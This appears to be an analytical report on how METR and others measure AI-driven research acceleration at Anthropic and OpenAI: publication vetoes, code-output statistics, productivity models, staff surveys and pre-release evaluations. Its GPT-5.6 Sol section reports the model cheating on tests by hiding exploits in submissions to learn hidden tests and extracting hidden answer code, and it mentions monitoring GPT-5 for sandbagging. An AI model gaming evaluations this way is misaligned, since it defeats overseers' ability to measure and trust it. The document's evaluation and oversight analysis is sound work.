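METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April, and the updated version allows for two corrections that METR expected from Anthropic. One would clarify that an employee had not answered directly, and the other would add "modest" to the description of the scaffolding improvements. The survey had asked only about modest improvements, so the Risk Report slightly overstated the survey's result. METR recommends that readers use the original version.

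Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's reviews. It also checked them before publication under a nondisclosure agreement, mainly to redact sensitive information, and made no redactions. METR says Anthropic had the veto because the two organisations were still testing the process. Anthropic let METR disclose throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have hidden the findings but not the review's existence. METR wants to limit such checks to redactions in future.

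Anthropic evidently didn't use the veto, since METR published a critical review. But a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften its criticism before the company sees a draft, and readers could not tell. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could request an outside review for the August 2026 Risk Report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so.

### What the output figures measure

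In May 2026, Anthropic could attribute more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase to Claude. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers the May figure conservative because it can't trace every line to its source and the remaining lines include automatically generated code. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. These shares don't measure productivity, since a team could let Claude write all its code and finish no more work than before.

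The eightfold increase is in lines of code merged per person per day, from a period before coding agents to the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic gives the earlier period as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per person was constant from 2021 to 2024, so averaging over those years or using 2024 alone gives about the same baseline, but including 2025 would raise it. The figure is a mean over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few very productive people could account for much of the rise. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

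If contributors now merge eight times as many lines and Claude wrote 80% of them, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything a contributor used to merge. People at Anthropic now write little code by hand, so most of this remainder is probably generated code or Claude's work that Anthropic failed to attribute to it. If much of it is generated code, the eightfold figure exaggerates even the growth in code that a person or Claude wrote.

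The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers more than coding. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 for less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

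Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its work records and Slack messages of July 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, including 378 at the finest. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model chose the level of AI contribution.

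The rise from 1% to 26% doesn't mean Claude did 26 times as much research. If many tasks were just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to AL4. The result also depends on how much weight each category gets and whether the grader applied the same standard to both months. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

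People could check the grader by rating a random sample of categories without seeing Claude's ratings. With 100 categories, they could estimate a share near 26% to within about nine points, which would be enough to reveal a large bias but not a small one. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

Another figure that depends on Claude's judgment looks high next to OpenAI's results. Anthropic reported that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. A session counted as a success if a Claude judge decided that the agent had clearly done the job without needing correction. At OpenAI, agents completed 13% of 4–8 hour tasks without help in March and 35% in October. But Anthropic sorts tasks by how clearly they are defined, and an open-ended task may take only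 an hour. The two companies would be easier to compare if success rates were grouped by how long tasks take people.

### From eight times the code to twice the output

METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued in July that the eightfold rise in code probably means AI has more than doubled the output of individual Anthropic researchers. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

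Kwa estimates what he calls serial researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher twice as fast at everything. Since coding is only part of research, eight times the code can't simply mean eight times the research. Kwa starts with a standard formula from economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He assumes that AI helps only with code, so the amount of other work stays the same. If code grows by a factor M, then

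uplift = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

With M = 8, the uplift exceeds 2 if researchers used to spend more than a third of their time coding. This makes β important, and Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary it.

Cobb–Douglas also assumes that researchers can partly make up for a lack of one kind of work by doing more of the other. Kwa relaxes this assumption with a more general formula:

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

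The elasticity σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. Extra code is of little use without more ideas and analysis when σ is small, but is almost as good as extra work of any other kind when σ is large. At σ = 1, the formula reduces to Cobb–Douglas.

Kwa then assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. This gives an equation for the growth in code, M, in terms of the uplift U and the speed-up g for each hour of coding:

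M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Anthropic reported M, so for any value of σ we can calculate how much faster coding must have become, how researchers must have changed their schedules, and how much more they must have achieved.

| Elasticity σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114× | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75 |
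| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. If code can't easily replace other work, researchers will spend less time coding, so they can produce eight times the code only if AI has made coding extremely fast. They can use the time they save for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output.

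The cancellation is almost exact when M is close to e² (about 7.4) and weaker for other values. If only half of Anthropic's code were comparable to the old code, M would be 4. The uplift would then range from 1.87 at σ = 2 to 2.14 at σ = 0.5, so whether it exceeded 2 would depend on σ.

Kwa also considers a version in which AI helps less with important code than with routine code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, an eightfold rise could mean that routine code became 22.6 times as fast to write and important code only 2.8 times. The uplift would then be 2.49. It ranges from 2.33 to 2.66 across the time splits that Kwa finds plausible.

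All of these results depend on the assumption that a line of code written in 2026 is comparable to an older one. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers who had worked both with and without AI added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it (range 1.22 to 2.57). That estimate comes from only ten people, who used much older models. If Anthropic's code has also become 1.83 times as long, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's model with routine and important code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

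Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and reached 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Longer code could explain the later increases only if newer models wrote much longer code than their predecessors, and he has heard little to suggest that they do.

Researchers may also now produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Researchers may also write too much code because working with an agent is fun, which would violate the assumption that they use their time well. If much of the increase came from staff who don't do research, the effect on research would be smaller.

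Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's, takes these objections more seriously. He suggests that AI-written code might be 1.5 times as long for the same function and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code as before, which gives an uplift of 1.6 under Kwa's simplest formula.

Kwa's central estimate is 2.5. His argument shows that an uplift below 2 requires a large overstatement in the code figure, researchers who spent little time coding before AI, or poor use of time, but it doesn't rule out any of these. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers spend coding, which would help determine σ, and by having engineers estimate how many lines in a sample of merged code were necessary.

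### Individual output and the pace of progress

Anthropic concluded in April that AI was "well short of" causing a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its AI progress. This doesn't contradict an uplift above 2, because uplift refers to how much a person gets done rather than how fast the company's models improve.

Twice the output per person doesn't mean twice as many finished projects, because code review is a bottleneck and Anthropic has far more new ideas than it can pursue. Capabilities may improve more slowly still, because the best ideas may come first and large experiments need more computing power.

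For a rough conversion, Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of AI research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

Holding computing power constant shows the part of the speedup due to AI assistance. An uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed requires an uplift of 3.52. The table applies Kwa's simplest formula and this conversion to Anthropic's figures. The last column shows the results if half the lines in each quarter added nothing of value.

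| Period | Code per person, relative to 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Pace of research | Pace if half the code has no value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Early 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Spring 2026 | 8× | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Anthropic probably did most of the work on Mythos Preview in late 2025 and early 2026. For that period, the formula gives a pace of at most 1.3 to 1.6 times normal. This fits Anthropic's conclusion that people, rather than AI assistance, were mainly responsible for the jump in the model's score on its capabilities index.

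The figures for later months come closer to a doubling of the pace of research. Kwa notes that a simple extrapolation puts code output above ten times the old level by the end of June. He also calculates that the uplift would be higher if AI also made other work faster, for example 1.3 times as fast. Under both assumptions, the uplift is 3.6 and research moves at just over twice its normal pace. If half the code has no value, that falls to about 1.7 times. The published figures therefore don't show whether research at Anthropic reached twice its normal pace in the summer.

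Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Kwa can't assess the estimate of AI's contribution because Anthropic hasn't published the method behind it.

Kwa also worries about the threshold itself, because growth in computing power speeds up research but doesn't count toward an AI-attributable doubling. If Anthropic had eight times as much computing power in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.52, the formula would give a pace 5.1 times as fast, and Anthropic would only then reach its threshold. A result below the threshold therefore doesn't show that progress is slow enough for safety work to keep up.

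### How well people judge their own productivity

Anthropic also asks employees how much AI helps them. In a survey of 16 people, estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700% more output, with a median of 100%, or double the output. In March 2026, the company polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated that, on projects they would have worked on anyway, they produced around four times as much as they would have without AI.

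These medians don't show that the uplift doubled in a month, because Anthropic surveyed different people each time. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions what the higher figure means. One straightforward reading is that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in each hour. Under Greenblatt's formula, that would make research 2.1 times as fast, which conflicts with Anthropic's claim that the speedup was well short of a doubling.

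The conflict disappears if employees overestimated their gains, as Anthropic expects they did to some extent, or if AI made them four times as productive on some projects but not in all their work. People outside the company had raised similar doubts about earlier results. RE-Bench researcher Hjalmar Wijk wrote, in a post reproduced by LessWrong member wunan, that he suspected the uplift estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were inflated. Heavy users' estimates had a median of 2x and a mean above 3x.

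METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that such estimates can be wrong. METR randomly decided for each task whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. If these figures mean 1.2 and 0.8 times their normal speed, they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the median in Anthropic's poll from 4 to about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate. But unlike Anthropic's staff, the developers were partly inexperienced with AI tools, so there is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size.

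The slowdown finding is out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), newer data suggest that recent models make developers materially faster. METR also warns that its trial design no longer gives reliable results. Some developers refused to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to do it without AI. AI helped less with the remaining tasks, so the measured gain was probably too low. Developers also now run several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task takes.

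METR has looked for alternatives to surveys. One of its research notes uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to look for an upper limit on productivity gains. Transcripts record what people asked an agent to do, so they depend less on memory than surveys do. But researchers still have to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and judge whether anyone would have done it.

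Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work. Kwa cites an average self-reported uplift of around 2 from a METR survey, probably this one. That matches the median answer from 16 Anthropic employees about Opus 4.6, so their answers look ordinary. The agreement doesn't show that either figure is accurate, since both groups may have overestimated their gains in the same way. It also doesn't check the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview, because most people outside Anthropic couldn't use that model.

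## METR's evaluations before release

METR can sometimes find out why a score looks odd, while an outsider who only has a system card must guess. OpenAI and Anthropic have let METR run their models before release, read the models' reasoning and see some unpublished results. METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, but companies give it access and tokens, which it also uses for its other research.

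The company still decides when METR gets the model, what background information comes with it, and often what METR may publish.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR had tested models in partnership with their developers since GPT-4 in 2023. In February 2025, with GPT-4.5, it also tried verifying a developer's internal results for the first time.

METR added a checklist of assurances from OpenAI to its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR reported that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. It also had an AI monitor read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The monitor helped METR decide that sandbagging was unlikely, and it caught many cases of cheating. According to Delaney and colleagues, METR had access to the model for three weeks before release.

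METR published the assurances in more detail when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. OpenAI stated that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. These assurances address explanations for a low score that an outsider can't rule out, such as weak elicitation. But METR did not verify them and assumed for its assessment that they were true. They are most credible if OpenAI expects that somebody would eventually discover a false one.

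METR had a tight schedule. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November, and OpenAI declared the second version final on 11 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this version and said METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

METR estimated that the new model had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (95% interval 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes). GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the new model was roughly on trend. METR also gave it two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. It failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had.

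Because METR had the transcripts, it could check whether faulty tasks had lowered the result. It read many failed runs and identified seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the model's horizon by 28% to 3 hours 28 minutes, but it raised GPT-5's by just as much, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed. Readers of OpenAI's system cards couldn't check its bottleneck test for faulty problems, and OpenAI took eleven months to disclose that some were unsolvable.

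METR also tried OpenAI's own Codex harness, and the estimated horizon fell below one hour. The task sets weren't identical, and METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different work. Even so, the harness seems to have mattered far more than the step from GPT-5 to its successor, which is a reason for caution when comparing a developer's and an outsider's results for the same model if they used different tools.

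### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. For the evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and access to the model's raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up Codex, updated answers to a risk questionnaire, and scores from other benchmarks.

This was more than METR had for most models, but METR still couldn't produce a usable time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in its standard harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

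METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The table compares the results with those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and with an invented example.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 2 h 45 min | 11.3 h (95% interval 5–40 h) | 12 h |
| Discard | – | 71 h (13–11,400 h) | 37 h |
| Count as successes | about 3 h 48 min | over 270 h (no interval given) | 226 h |

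In the invented example, a model completes 85% of one-hour tasks honestly. On 16-hour tasks, it completes 45% honestly, cheats on 25% and fails the other 30%. As in the earlier estimates, the horizon comes from a straight line relating the log-odds of success to the logarithm of task length.

If cheating counts as failure, success falls from 85% on one-hour tasks to 45% on 16-hour tasks, and the line crosses 50% at 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate on 16-hour tasks is 70%, and the flatter line doesn't reach 50% until 226 hours, far longer than any task in the example. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves 45 successes in 75 attempts at 16 hours, or 60%, and gives a horizon of 37 hours.

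A handful of tasks can have this effect because METR has few long ones. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its current suite take a person eight hours or longer, so a quarter of those is about eight tasks. Lee explains that METR needs tasks a model can't do to put an upper limit on its ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. Once a model also cheats on long tasks, the few remaining failures determine the result.

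With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the choice mattered much less. METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and people confirmed 14 of them as cheating. Counting those 14 as successes raised the horizon by only about an hour, probably because the model still failed many longer tasks without cheating.

After discarding the attempts, METR had no data for several of its informative long tasks, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so wide. Its upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

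None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success can overestimate the model, since finding the answer in a hidden file may be much easier than doing the work. Discarding the attempts assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were no harder for it than similar tasks on which it didn't. METR could narrow the range by closing the loopholes and running those tasks again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often models cheat.

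How flagged trials are counted also matters when outsiders compare METR's results with a company's. Anthropic excludes them from its training-task average. Excluding them gave 71 hours for Sol, while METR's standard rule gave 11.3. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers for Sol a robust measurement, so they can't support that ranking or a higher one.

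### METR's judgment without a reliable score

METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It inferred from this that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

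METR's conclusion relies on OpenAI's benchmark scores, so it is a less independent check than it first appears and can't count as separate confirmation of those scores. METR's summary doesn't name the benchmarks or describe any attempt to reproduce the results. If OpenAI had elicited the model's abilities poorly, or left out its best results, METR's conclusion could be wrong for the same reason as OpenAI's. OpenAI also had an interest in a low score, since a Critical rating could have forced it to halt development, though nothing suggests that it manipulated the scores.

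Later tests give better support because they don't rely on OpenAI's figures. Sol did worse than Claude Opus 5 in Prime Intellect's speedrun study, and in the study by Kirgis and colleagues it failed in nearly the same ways as Claude Opus 4.8. These results cover only two kinds of work, but a model far ahead of its competitors would probably have done better on at least one.

The trend makes the highest estimate, 270 hours, hard to believe. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. If the best horizon doubles every four months, it should have reached about 27 hours by late June, which lies inside both intervals METR published for Sol. Reaching 270 hours would have required about 18 months of ordinary progress in less than five months.

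But METR tests new models partly to find out whether one has broken the trend, and it can't learn that by assuming the trend continues. For example, in November 2025, METR used a deliberately aggressive extrapolation for OpenAI's models to get a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. METR then estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April.

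This doesn't refute the forecast, since Anthropic built Mythos Preview and METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. METR had also warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend. Still, another company's model had exceeded the 13-hour worst case within five months, so the trend is a weak basis for ruling out surprises.

METR's conclusion about the Critical threshold is easier to defend than an exact ranking. That threshold requires a superhuman research scientist or a sustained fivefold speed-up, and even a 50% horizon of 71 hours, less than two working weeks, wouldn't clearly meet it. METR gave no view in its summary on the lower High threshold, for which it would matter a great deal whether the true horizon was 11 hours or 270.

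### Claude Opus 5.5 and the October assessment

In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, METR considered whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated that research while Anthropic was developing the model. Testing a model can help answer the first question, but the second requires information from inside the company.

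METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days for its capability tests, which used five tasks. One was a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun. Another used a dataset of conceptual arguments to test a kind of reasoning that coding benchmarks mostly leave out. This is useful because the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed through poor research judgment rather than poor engineering.

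In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic put the model's AI research capability at or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1. The company wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. It said the results of external testing were consistent with this.

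"Consistent" is a fair word, but it doesn't mean that METR confirmed Anthropic's claim. METR asked about *dramatic* acceleration, and it might not call a doubling dramatic. It also stated that it wasn't trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text that appeared in Anthropic's card, so the two documents aren't separate sources.

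METR came much closer to answering the second question in the autumn. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR used extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

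METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, to avoid helping other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to weigh it. Readers therefore know that an outsider examined the evidence, but can't check whether another outsider would have interpreted it the same way.

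METR's *Updates* lists its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, also dated 5 November. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure. Other researchers can run public models too and compare results.

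### Who approves the text

METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its posts. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information and intellectual property. It says their review didn't change its conclusions or tone, and that it can freely publish any part of the work that relies only on information that is now public.

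OpenAI nevertheless had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR discloses this and warns readers not to treat the evaluations as robust formal oversight. The restriction matters most when METR finds something alarming. A reassuring report would probably be published under almost any agreement, so readers learn less from it if they don't know whether an alarming one could have been published too.

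The terms have improved in one respect. In the October assessment, METR had an explicit right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether it was important.

METR can avoid most of these restrictions by evaluating a model after release, without the developer's involvement, as it has done with models from DeepSeek and Qwen. But METR then has no access to the developer's unpublished results and may not see the model's raw reasoning. The developer may also have been using the model internally for months before the evaluation.

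### What outsiders ask developers to publish

METR has proposed that developers work with it to produce and publish evidence about internal AI development. Part of the proposal is about analysing how much AI automation accelerates the growth of capabilities inside a company. That acceleration is close to the quantity in Anthropic's safety threshold, and neither a benchmark score nor a count of merged code measures it directly.

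In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a broader set of measurements. They regard capability tests as leading indicators but note that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out work such as generating and choosing research ideas. They also want companies to run trials that compare people with AI, survey their staff, and record how researchers spend their time. Other measures include the number of researchers, how the company uses its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital.

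Some of these would fill gaps in the calculations about Anthropic. Historical records of working time could replace Kwa's assumption about how much researchers coded before they had AI. Figures on computing power would help separate the effect of AI assistance from that of more chips.

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, computing power and capital share relatively easy for companies to track, time records somewhat harder, and randomised trials much harder. They don't think any single measure is reliable enough alone. A fall in the number of researchers, for example, could mean that AI was doing their work or that the company was short of money. If spending on computing power rose at the same time, automation would be the more likely explanation.

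They accept that companies will want to keep some of this information secret and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. These totals would reveal a general acceleration but wouldn't help anyone check an individual company's claim. In the meantime, independent researchers could estimate headcount and computing power from public sources and design surveys for several companies to use.

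Delaney and colleagues focus on models that companies use internally. They propose risk reports that would include results from tests of AI research and software engineering, along with measures of how much the model contributes to real research. They want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model, even one it doesn't plan to release. Outsiders would then see evidence about a model such as Mythos Preview near the start of its internal use instead of at its announcement.

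They also argue that a shared reporting template would make companies easier to compare. The template would need to set common bands of task length and a single definition of human help to make the success rates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents comparable.

To check an internal test score, readers would also need to know the number of tasks and attempts, the harness, and the score of at least one older model on each new suite. They would need to know how often the model cheated and how the developer counted the attempts where it did. A developer could publish all of this in a short table without revealing any tasks.
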